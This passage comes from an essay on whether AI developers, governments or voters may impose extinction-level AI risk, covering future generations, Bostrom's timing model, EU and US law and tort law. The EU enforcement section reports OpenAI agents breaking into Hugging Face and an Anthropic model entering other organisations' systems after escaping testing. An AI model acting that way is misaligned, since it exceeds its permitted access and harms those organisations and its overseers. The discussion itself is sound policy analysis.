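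Supporters of racing could say that a rival's superintelligence is a similar emergency. But unlike with an asteroid, the government's own actions affect how dangerous its rival is. The government can negotiate with the rival, and its racing may make the rival go faster.

Reversing the countries is a useful test of whether voters can authorise AI risks for people abroad. If American voters could authorise a 5% chance of extinction for people in China, Chinese citizens could authorise the same risk for Americans. Few American officials would accept that. An elected government may have the authority to accept a risk for its own people, but it needs some other justification for imposing that risk on everyone else.

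### Giving everyone affected a say

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. It explains why a town should have a say in whether a company builds a chemical plant next door. But taken literally, it would give almost everyone a say in almost everything. American interest rates affect farmers in Kenya, but few people think those farmers should help choose the head of the US central bank.

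The principle is also circular, as the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007. Who is affected by a decision may depend on what the decision is, so nobody can know who should vote until after the vote. Some philosophers prefer to give a say only to people who must obey the decision, usually a country's own residents.

The all-affected principle applies unusually clearly to extinction. Everyone would die, so there is no need to work out who is affected or whose stake is trivial. But no existing institution gives everyone a say.

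A treaty body could come closest, but its members would be governments, some of which do not answer to their own citizens. If each state had one vote, a majority of states could represent well under a tenth of humanity. If votes were proportional to population, India and China would have over a third of them. The risk would also remain if a capable country refused to join.

In Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, the columnist Steven Boykey Sidley proposes putting AI to a vote. He quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who complains that about six people are deciding the future of eight billion. Sidley admits he has no idea what the ballot should ask. The wording would matter a great deal (see "Surveys and citizens' panels on acceptable AI risk"), and many governments would not allow a free vote.

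A referendum would also leave people exposed against their will. Nearly 30% of people are under 18. If all 5.7 billion adults voted and 60% accepted the risk, about 2.3 billion would have refused it. A majority can reasonably bind a minority on many questions, but the case for doing so is weaker when people in the minority could die and have no way to leave. A rule could require a larger majority, though people who wanted AI's medical benefits might then object that a small minority was blocking them.

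Lovely (2026, *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*) thinks people would reject the attempt to build AI that can replace them if they could vote on it. Polls do not clearly support him, since more Americans want to slow AI down than to stop it. But he identifies a real tension in Amodei's position. Amodei says "legitimate democratic processes" should govern AI, while his company builds it before any such process has approved the risk.

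Combining institutions could make up for some of their individual weaknesses. For example, citizens' assemblies in many countries could recommend a limit on acceptable risk, governments could write it into a treaty, and inspectors could check whether each new model stayed within it. This would still exclude some people, but it would give those exposed to the risk far more control than a decision by a company's board would.

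### "Someone less careful will build it anyway"

Many people who accept that developers lack a mandate still defend building AI by arguing that a less careful developer would otherwise do it. Amodei writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He rejects comparing AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a careful company could make everyone safer by taking part.

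Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, and its chance is 20% if a careful company stays out of the AI race and 18% if it joins. Joining would then reduce expected deaths by 160 million. It would also lower each person's own risk, so each person has a reason to want the company to join.

But the company now endangers people itself. Suppose that 5 of the 18 percentage points come from its own models and 13 from its rivals, who have become more careful because of its example. The company has then reduced the risk from others by 7 points and added 5 of its own. Someone who counts only expected harm will approve of this, but someone who believes in a right not to be endangered can object that preventing one risk does not automatically entitle the company to impose another.

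Even if a company is right to join an AI race, that does not give it standing to accept risks for the public. Suppose a bus with a drunk driver has a 20% chance of crashing, and a slightly less drunk passenger takes the wheel, which cuts the chance to 18%. He is right to do it if he has no better option. But the other passengers did not put him in charge, so he should pull over if they ask him to, and hand over the wheel if a sober driver appears. If he could have taken the keys and stopped the bus, he has no good defence for driving it.

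The company is in a similar position. If the figures are correct and it cannot stop the race, it may be justified in joining. That is stronger than an excuse, which would only reduce the blame for doing something wrong. But the justification lasts only while the company has no safer option, so it should support an enforceable agreement that would stop every developer, including itself.

The figures are also hard to trust. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by far more than two percentage points, and a company that expects to make billions has a strong motive to believe that its presence helps. The company may also speed up the race through its customers, investors and discoveries. Suppose the 18% estimate leaves this out, and each year of lost safety research adds 4 percentage points to the risk. Joining then does more harm than good if it brings dangerous AI forward by more than six months.

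Every competitor can make the same argument, and all of them can be telling the truth. This table gives the chance of catastrophe in an invented race between two companies:

| | Company B stays out | Company B builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company A stays out | 0% | 20% |
| Company A builds | 20% | 18% |

If B is building, A lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18% by joining, and the same is true of B if A is building. Each can truthfully say that it makes the world safer by joining, but together they create an 18% risk that would not exist if both stayed out. "Someone else will build it" is a good reason for A to join only if A cannot persuade or force B to stop.

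Cremer and Kemp doubt that powerful technologies are as inevitable as this defence assumes. The United States tried to extend the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, but a 1976 convention banned the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research, so governments can sometimes give up a military technology. AI would be harder to give up because it also makes money, and many people expect it to be far more useful in war than changing the weather.

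### Carlsmith's position

Joe Carlsmith accepts much of the case against AI developers, but he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He explains why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

He thinks the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself could play an important part in this. He believes no private company should be able to expose everyone alive to such a danger. Ideally, no single government or international project could do so either, though he is less sure this is achievable.

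Carlsmith also thinks nobody has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. He describes the best available plan as getting lucky or having less capable AI systems solve the problem. People would have little experience with those systems and might struggle to check their work, and some of the systems might be working against the people using them. He does not believe the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. He argues that even entirely selfish people would probably do better if developers waited at least a few years to learn more about safety.

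The only viable justification left for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it. Carlsmith would prefer to remove this justification through agreements and enforcement that stop everyone until they understand the dangers much better. He does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone, because some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does. But he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

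His reasons for working at Anthropic do not depend on the company having a right to impose the risk. He believes it probably does more good than harm, since it can study the most capable models, publish evidence of danger, set better standards and support regulation. He is uncertain about this, but he doesn't think the company's overall effect settles whether he should work there, because a person can do valuable safety work even inside an organisation that makes the world worse overall.

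Critics can object that the organisation will use such a person's talent and reputation to go faster. Carlsmith grants that employees should by default expect to strengthen whatever their employer is doing, good or bad. He replies that the effect of a particular job can outweigh this, and that someone has to learn how to make AI safe even if governments slow its development. He also acknowledges that a salary and shares in the company could distort his judgement. He planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave.

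One reader says the essay reads like a complete argument against taking the job, and thinks Carlsmith overlooked opposing companies like Anthropic from outside, for instance by working towards an international treaty. Carlsmith does discuss working for restraint from outside, but argues that this is not always better, because developers can support restraint by sharing evidence of danger and backing regulation. He leaves mostly unanswered the harder question of whether he should have become a campaigner himself.

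Another reader asks whether investors would replace Amodei if he took Anthropic out of the race. This would be difficult because a trust can elect most of the board, but the reader notes that a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust first. If so, even a chief executive who wanted to take the company out of the race might not be able to.

Carlsmith's position is consistent. Someone who opposes absolute monarchy can still advise a king against starting a war without making the king's rule legitimate. But the adviser's presence may make the king look more trustworthy than he is. Carlsmith tried to limit this effect by publishing his disagreements with the company before he joined.

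### The case that developers need no mandate

Some people reject the demand for authorisation altogether. Sidley describes an older view in which companies build products, customers decide whether they are worth the price, and governments occasionally ban something dangerous. Nobody held a world vote before the first printing press or power station. Smallpox vaccination went on to save hundreds of millions of lives, but a vote on it in 1800 might well have failed because many people were afraid of putting material from cows into children.

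Early vaccination, however, mainly endangered the people who received it, and doctors could stop if too many fell ill. Most countries have stricter rules for technologies that could seriously harm bystanders. A company cannot open a nuclear power station without a licence, even though an accident there could not kill everyone on Earth. The history of useful inventions therefore supports letting developers release ordinary software without permission, but it offers much less support for letting them risk human extinction.

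Refusing a technology also imposes losses on people who did not agree to them. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom, whom Cremer and Kemp quote, thinks that giving up technological development could itself be a catastrophe. A government that delays AI may be deciding for a dying patient in another country who did not elect it and would gladly take the risk.

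The four tests therefore apply to a delay as well as to a release. A delay is easier to justify in one respect, because the people living under it can reconsider it every year and end it if the evidence improves. But this does little for a patient with six months to live, who may die before the delay ends.

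## Accepting risks for people not yet born

A dying patient who objects to a delay can at least protest or write to a newspaper, but someone born in 2150 can do nothing about a decision that a company makes in 2026. Future people can't bargain either. Two countries whose power stations pollute each other's air can agree to fit filters, but future people have nothing to offer in return for cleaner air or safer AI. They also can't retaliate, so players in the intergenerational goods game could empty the pool without fearing the players who came after them.

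An injury does not matter less because it happens later. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, imagines someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. That person has harmed the child, even though the child did not exist when he left the glass. Parfit therefore rejects the practice, common in economics, of giving harms less weight the further they lie in the future. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

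The launch of a powerful AI system would affect which children people have, which makes it hard to say whom a reckless launch harms. The example of the glass avoids this difficulty because the glass does not affect which child walks through the wood.

### People who owe their lives to a risky launch

Each person grew from one particular egg and sperm, so Parfit claims that if someone's parents had not conceived them within a month of when they did, that person would never have existed. A major policy changes where people work, whom they marry and when they have children. Parfit thinks that after a century or two, everyone in a community might owe their existence to such a policy. He asks how many people could truly say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

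Suppose a company launches a superintelligent system in 2030 instead of spending ten more years on safety. The system cures many diseases, but a flaw in it causes a famine in 2150 that kills a million people. The extra ten years of work would have removed the flaw. One victim, Amina, dies at 30. If the company had waited, her grandparents would never have met, so she would not have existed. If her 30 years were worth living, the early launch was not worse for her than waiting. The same is true of the other victims, yet most people would think the company had done something badly wrong.

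Parfit uses the term "non-identity problem" for the difficulty of explaining what is wrong with such choices. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* quotes him as writing that he "would be tempted to suppress the argument", because he did not want people to care less about the distant effects of their policies.

The problem does not apply to complaints against the company by people who were already alive in 2030. A woman who was a baby at the launch would have existed without it, so if a flaw in the system ruins her, the launch has made her worse off.

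Some philosophers accept the surprising conclusion that choices like the early launch are not wrong if they make nobody worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* attributes this view to David Boonin, who thinks such choices seem wrong because people who are badly off usually could have been better off.

Parfit argues instead that if the same number of people would live either way, an outcome is worse if people have worse lives in it. He illustrates this with two medical programmes that would each prevent a disability in 1,000 children a year. One treats women during pregnancy, so it helps children who would exist anyway. The other warns women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving, so they have different, healthy children. Cancelling the second programme would make no child worse off, but Parfit thinks the two are equally worthwhile.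 By the same reasoning, the famine is just as bad as if its victims would have existed anyway.

His principle does not cover choices that change how many people live. One way to extend it is to prefer whichever outcome has the most total well-being. This implies that a world of 2 trillion people with lives barely worth living, at 1 unit of well-being each, would be better than a world of 10 billion flourishing people at 100 units each. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

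Another answer, particularly suited to risky decisions, is that Amina can object to the early launch because it gives her worse prospects if she exists and does little to improve her chance of existing. In 2030, that chance is minute whatever the company does, because it depends on countless later accidents. This answer does not solve every version of the problem, since some choices are necessary for a particular person to exist.

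### Whether extinction wrongs people who never exist

A disaster that killed everyone would cause only about 1% more deaths (80 million) than one that killed 99% of the world's eight billion people and left survivors who rebuilt. *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (Kellis and Torres, 2025) contrasts two main responses to this comparison. On an equivalence view, extinction as such makes no important moral difference, while on a further-loss view it is also bad because of what would have come later.

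*What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns, 2017) takes a contractualist approach, on which extinction is wrong only because of the pain, death and psychological trauma it would cause existing people, not because millions of people would never be born or civilisation would be lost. On views like this, if everyone freely decided to let humanity die out, they would wrong nobody. But this does little to excuse a reckless AI developer, because killing eight billion people against their will would still be a terrible wrong.

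Other philosophers think the future lives that extinction would prevent matter enormously. If eight billion people were born in each century for the next million years, there would be 80 trillion future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point would then save 8 billion of them on average, about as many as there are people alive today. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that even merely possible people can have a claim to exist.

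A couple who decide not to have a child do not seem to wrong the child they might have had. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality favours making existing people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. Adding up the value of future lives could also require people alive today to make almost unlimited sacrifices. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses the non-identity problem to argue that people may not have a duty to put the far future first, even if it matters most to how good an outcome is.

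A middle view is that people have reasons to prevent extinction because of what they value now and what earlier generations left them. Samuel Scheffler points out that people want the things they care about to last, and extinction would end all of them. Frick argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art might be. Kaczmarek and Beard think, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, that causing extinction would wrong ancestors who gave up lives and livelihoods for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Finneron-Burns (2021) replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* that their argument assumes, without support, that people benefit from being brought into existence.

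Another possible reason to avoid extinction is that it would cut off long projects such as science. Knutzen (2023) develops this suggestion, which comes from Jonathan Bennett, in *Unfinished Business*. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but quantum mechanics is only about 100. Unlike Scheffler, Knutzen emphasises progress over preservation. A civilisation that survived under AI but could no longer develop would lose much of what he values.

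Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects to giving humanity a value beyond the welfare of future people. If this extra value is 1,000 units and the welfare of everyone in a possible future adds up to −500, the total is positive, so that future would be better than extinction even though it contains more suffering than happiness. Fanciullo finds this implausible, and thinks it would be arbitrary to say the extra value vanishes whenever lives go badly on balance. But a defender could accept the result when the balance is only slightly negative. The objection also matters little when the choice is between extinction and a future in which most people would live well.

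On the middle view, extinction from AI would be much worse than the deaths alone, but not trillions of times worse. People who hold this view can therefore still give substantial weight to patients whom AI might save.

### Bostrom's argument about timing

How long to wait before launching superintelligence depends heavily on whether future people count. In his 2026 paper, the source of the 97% break-even risk, Bostrom deliberately considers only people now alive. He calls this a person-affecting perspective, as opposed to an impersonal one that includes everyone who might ever live.

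In his basic timing model, each year of waiting makes a launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1 in 1,400), and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. People now alive get the most years of life on average if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

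(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should happen at a 19% risk of killing everyone. Below that level, another year of research would save fewer expected years of life than ordinary deaths would take. Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
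| 5% | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The wait can be shorter if progress is very fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

The results depend on a death rate that is too high for a short delay. If a 20% risk falls by 10% a year, using the current death rate of about 1 in 130 a year lengthens the wait from 8 months to 11 years. But that rate is too low for a long wait, because people now alive would die at higher rates as they aged, so the best wait is probably between 8 months and 11 years.

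Bostrom also considers a version in which safety progress is fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then study the real system instead of guessing about it. He supposes weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and much slower progress after that. The best plan is then often to reach this stage quickly and pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a close race, however, a developer would face the most pressure to launch just when Bostrom thinks a pause is most valuable. He acknowledges that leading developers are currently only a few months ahead of their rivals.

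Safety tests can improve the plan because the launch date can then depend on the results. In Bostrom's model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would therefore pass each test 80% of the time. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

### How the answer changes when future people count

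Bostrom set the impersonal analysis aside for later work that, he says in a note on the paper, "might never get done". But he cites his 2003 finding that very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk of extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) offers a way to estimate how long to wait. For humanity's survival, the danger of waiting is that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. Ordinary deaths during the wait do not end humanity's future, because later generations follow.

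If that chance is b per year, and a successful launch would remove it, the launch should happen when the risk from AI has fallen to b / (b + r). Starting again from a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best waits are:

| What counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people now alive | 1 in 40 die | 8 months | 19% |
| Humanity's survival, in a dangerous world | 1% chance of another extinction | 8 years | 8.7% |
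| Humanity's survival, in a safer world | 0.1% chance of another extinction | 29 years | 0.9% |

The last two rows use invented chances of extinction. They fit the conclusion of *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) that delay tends to help when the risk from AI is high compared with other threats to humanity. McAleese adds that a war could raise the danger from AI, as could a stock of unused computing power that allowed a sudden jump in capability after a pause.

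Some risk can be acceptable even when future people are counted. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and found that selfish people should accept even more. The developers' preferred date could therefore be too early for future generations, even if they made no mistakes and valued their own lives.

One reader of Bostrom's paper feared that people would cite a narrow calculation as a general case for going faster. Bostrom replied that the narrow view might be one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which several moral theories have seats. A caucus for the living that wanted to wait 8 months would have to negotiate with a caucus for future people that wanted to wait 29 years.

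Häggström, who called the paper's position abhorrent, objects on his own behalf as well as that of future people. He is 58 and worries that the race could kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom argues that older people tend to gain from an earlier launch, so Häggström's objection shows how much that conclusion depends on the estimated danger.

A higher average lifespan cannot by itself justify a gamble, because the gains and losses may also be divided unfairly among the living. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could instead represent the expected share of people who die. In the simplest model, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would then be worthwhile if the remaining 4% lived for 1,400 years, since the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Bostrom does not recommend such a launch, and his later models give less value to extra years in an already long life.

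### Three grounds for deciding on their behalf

Future people cannot choose for themselves, so someone alive today might claim to choose for them as their trustee, as their appointed representative, or on the basis of what they would agree to.

A trustee of a school's endowment looks after money for whichever pupils attend later. She doesn't need to know who they will be, so the non-identity problem does not undermine her duty. She may invest the money, but she may not stake all of it on one bet, or take a bet because she would keep the winnings. A developer who owns shares in the company building the AI would break this last rule. A trustee for future generations would usually favour caution, because someone born in 2300 would lose little if superintelligence arrived in 2060 instead of 2030, but would lose everything if humanity died out before then. The weakness of trusteeship is that future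 people cannot dismiss a bad trustee, so a court or another present-day authority would have to do it.

Hypothetical agreement is less convincing. Parfit describes a man, born to a 14-year-old mother, who wrote an angry letter to The Times after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's early life had been hard, but he was glad to be alive, and Parfit thinks he could waive any right to a better start. People born after a risky launch might likewise say they were glad it happened.

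People's gratitude for being alive can't justify everything that led to their existence. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who accept $50,000 to have a child and hand it over as a slave. Even if the child's life is worth living, and the child would not otherwise have existed, the contract is outrageous. The approval of people born after a successful AI launch would be poor evidence that the gamble was reasonable, because a failed launch might leave nobody alive to object.

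An appointed representative can argue for future people in existing institutions, and is responsible for doing so when companies and voters have reasons to ignore their interests. Future people would still have no vote, and two sincere representatives could disagree about whether future people would prefer AI earlier or later. The trustee's duty is a good guide for such a representative.

### The Welsh commissioner

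The National Assembly for Wales' *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* created a Future Generations Commissioner to "advise and assist public bodies". These bodies must set well-being objectives and consider the long-term effects of what they do. According to Minnis's *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (2026), the Auditor General for Wales also helps to oversee the system.

The commissioner's main formal power is to review how well a public body protects future generations' ability to meet their needs, and to recommend changes. The body must respond in writing and take reasonable steps to follow the recommendations, but it may refuse for a good reason or choose a different course, and the commissioner can't veto its decisions.

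The first review examined how public bodies spend money on goods and services. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Procuring well-being in Wales* (2021) made recommendations to nine of them, and the commissioner's office reports that this led to a new centre of excellence for procurement. The second review began in 2022 and examined how the Welsh Government applied the Act. By then the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had held this power for about six years, so formal reviews were rare.

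The procurement centre is a real change, but it does not show that later generations will be better off. Researchers would need to compare the bodies' contracts from before and after the review, and ideally also compare them with the contracts of similar bodies outside Wales.

A similar commissioner for AI could make a government publish its reasons for approving a dangerous model. A commissioner with only the Welsh powers could not stop the launch or require anything of a private developer. These limits would be serious if the launch could cause extinction, because a critical report afterwards would come too late to prevent it.

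### What later people could undo

If a model proves dangerous, a company can switch it off as long as it runs only on the company's own computers. Once the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it cannot recall every copy. The two kinds of release might carry the same initial risk, but people can later reverse only the first.

The chance to learn whether a system is safe can justify waiting. Suppose a launch has a 95% chance of bringing a benefit of 100. Waiting causes a loss of 10 but reveals whether the system is safe.

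| Choice | Loss if the system is unsafe | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now, if people can undo the damage | 100 | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90 |
| Launch now, if the damage is permanent | 1,000 | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 |
| Wait, then launch only if the system is safe | None | 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85 |

The company should launch immediately if people can undo the damage, and wait if they can't.

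Irreversible risks are even more serious when the people affected cannot be asked. If people alive today build a dam, their grandchildren can decide whether to keep it. That gives the grandchildren some control over what they inherit, though it does not amount to consent. Extinction would remove that control completely, and an AI-backed dictatorship could too, even if everyone born under it had a life worth living.

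*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the objection that almost every problem except alignment can wait, because an aligned superintelligence could help people solve the rest. This is a good reason to postpone decisions that people can still change later. It doesn't apply if a few people use an obedient superintelligence to make themselves impossible to remove from power.

Unlike people not yet born, the patients who would die during a delay can say what they want, and a fair decision has to give their interests weight. Bostrom also warns that a temporary pause could become permanent, either because each generation of officials might prefer to leave the danger to the next or because enforcing the pause required a worldwide system of control. A pause that ended automatically unless governments renewed it would reduce the first risk, and limiting the enforcers' powers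 would reduce the second, so that later generations could still decide to build the technology.

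## What the law lets developers decide

No government has yet imposed a pause on AI development. Most laws that cover frontier models let the developer decide first how much danger is acceptable. A regulator may question that decision later, and a court may examine it after someone is hurt.

### The European Union's acceptance criteria

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms they could cause. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the Act currently presumes that a model poses these risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act is binding but gives few details about how to comply, so the European Commission published a voluntary code in July 2025. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French company Mistral supported it, while Meta said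 it would not sign.

The code's safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, covers at least four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer:

1. defines measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do
2. explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this is a sound way to decide
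3. assesses the model against the tiers, leaving a safety margin for error
4. goes ahead only if it finds each risk, and all of them together, acceptable.

Suppose a developer decides not to release any model that can complete half of a set of weapon-design tasks. Its new model completes 45%, but its engineers think a skilled user could raise that to 55%. With a proper safety margin, the developer should treat the model as over the limit. It would then have to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

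The code sets no figure for an acceptable chance of catastrophe, so the developer chooses the limit and judges whether the model meets it. It must justify the result to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. But the justification is due only by the time the model goes on the market, and the developer does not have to wait for approval. The developer must also explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed, though it could meet that requirement by reporting that they don't.

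CSET sees an advantage in making companies fix their criteria in advance, because they can't then start accepting more risk just before a launch. This protection is only partial, because companies may update their criteria if they record what they changed and why. A developer that saw a rival catching up could therefore loosen its criteria a few months before its next release. The public might not find out, because companies have to publish summaries of these documents only in limited circumstances, according to CSET.

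The code's security requirements do not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download. This is reasonable, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but it means that one company can relieve its competitors of these requirements by publishing a powerful model.

### What the EU has enforced so far

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $1.4 billion at its May sales rate. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

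The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The EU can therefore stop a model, but it would normally do so after the developer had decided to go ahead.

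The first test concerns OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that entered the systems of three other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office asked both companies for information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. By late November each company had answered two rounds of questions, according to a Chinese-language report by Yam News (2026). The second round covered how many incidents had occurred, how many affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December and could open formal investigations that month, though Yam News reports that the decision could slip to January. The Commission has not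 found either company in breach or fined either one.

The companies may have a strong defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, thinks the exemption clearly covers the incidents. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the European market, and that Hugging Face has customers there. If Scannell is right, the Act may not cover a model that does serious harm before its developer tries to sell it. Signatories of the code have promised to assess risks during development too, but the code is voluntary.

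The AI Office may also lack the staff to challenge a developer's technical case. It gained a 38-person enforcement team in the summer of 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

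SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. Each developer sets its own thresholds in a framework, and if it does not follow that framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. At its May sales rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 11 minutes. A developer can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification.

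New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The bill that legislators originally passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but an amendment removed the ban. Under the ban, judges would have decided which risks were unreasonable, whatever the developer thought.

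Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that takes effect at the same time, also requires large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits beginning in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor could discover that a company was ignoring its own limits, a violation the company might never have disclosed. But a company with very loose limits could pass an audit that checks only whether it follows them.

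None of the three laws requires a developer to get a state agency's approval before releasing a model. They make it harder for a developer to hide the risks it has accepted, but still let it accept them. The federal law that Amodei proposed in November would allow the government to block dangerous models.

### When the state sets the limit

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a nuclear power station in the United States. The commission may grant one only if it finds that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. In a 1986 policy statement, the commission set the goal that accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. It took the existing risk to be about 5 in 10,000 a year, which makes the limit 5 in 10 million. The commission uses this figure to guide its rules,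 not as a condition of each licence.

If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next ten years, each person's risk would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 2,000 times the nuclear goal.

Nuclear licensing also makes it harder for competition to reduce safety. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. A company therefore can't get a licence for a plant below that standard by showing that a safer one would be too expensive to compete. Neighbours and anyone else whose interests a licence may affect can ask for a hearing to object, but they can't veto the licence.

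AI would be harder to license in this way. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves fail and combine those estimates into a risk for the whole plant. Nobody has a comparable method for estimating the chance of losing control of an AI system. A licensing law could still require a developer to show that its model is safe enough, and forbid release if the evidence is too weak to tell. Under the EU code, the developer first decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough.

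A licensing agency can make bad decisions too. Critics of American nuclear regulation argue that it made reactors so expensive that utilities kept burning coal, which kills many more people through air pollution than nuclear power does. An agency that blocked a useful medical AI could also cause deaths. An agency's advantage over a developer is that it does not profit from the licence and works under a public law that elected representatives can change.

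### People who never agreed to the risk

Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, treats someone who accepts a danger differently from a bystander. In a 1929 New York case, a man named Murphy broke his kneecap on the Flopper, a moving belt at an amusement park that threw its riders off balance. He had watched other people fall before he stepped on. The court held that he could not recover damages because he had accepted the danger, a rule lawyers call assumption of risk.

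Murphy could accept the risk only for himself. If a piece of the machine had flown off and hit someone walking past the park, his decision to ride would have been no defence against that person's claim. California's highest court applied similar reasoning to dangerous products in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). A car swerved into oncoming traffic, apparently because a defect had made its drive shaft come loose, and hit another car. The court let the people in the other car sue the manufacturer, although they had bought nothing from it. It reasoned that buyers can at least inspect a car or choose a maker they trust, but other people on the road cannot.

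A chatbot's terms of service could limit its users' claims for some of their own losses. The terms would not normally take away the claims of a hospital patient who has never used the chatbot but is injured when someone else uses it to shut down the hospital's computers.

In most such cases, a court would have to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Under a version of the test that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose a $2 billion security system would have cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The system would have prevented $10 billion of expected harm, so the developer should have paid for it.

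The developer could not defend itself just by showing that its rivals had no such system either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios for weather forecasts. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Hand's court held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. This standard is stricter than the safety frameworks that let a developer relax its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones.

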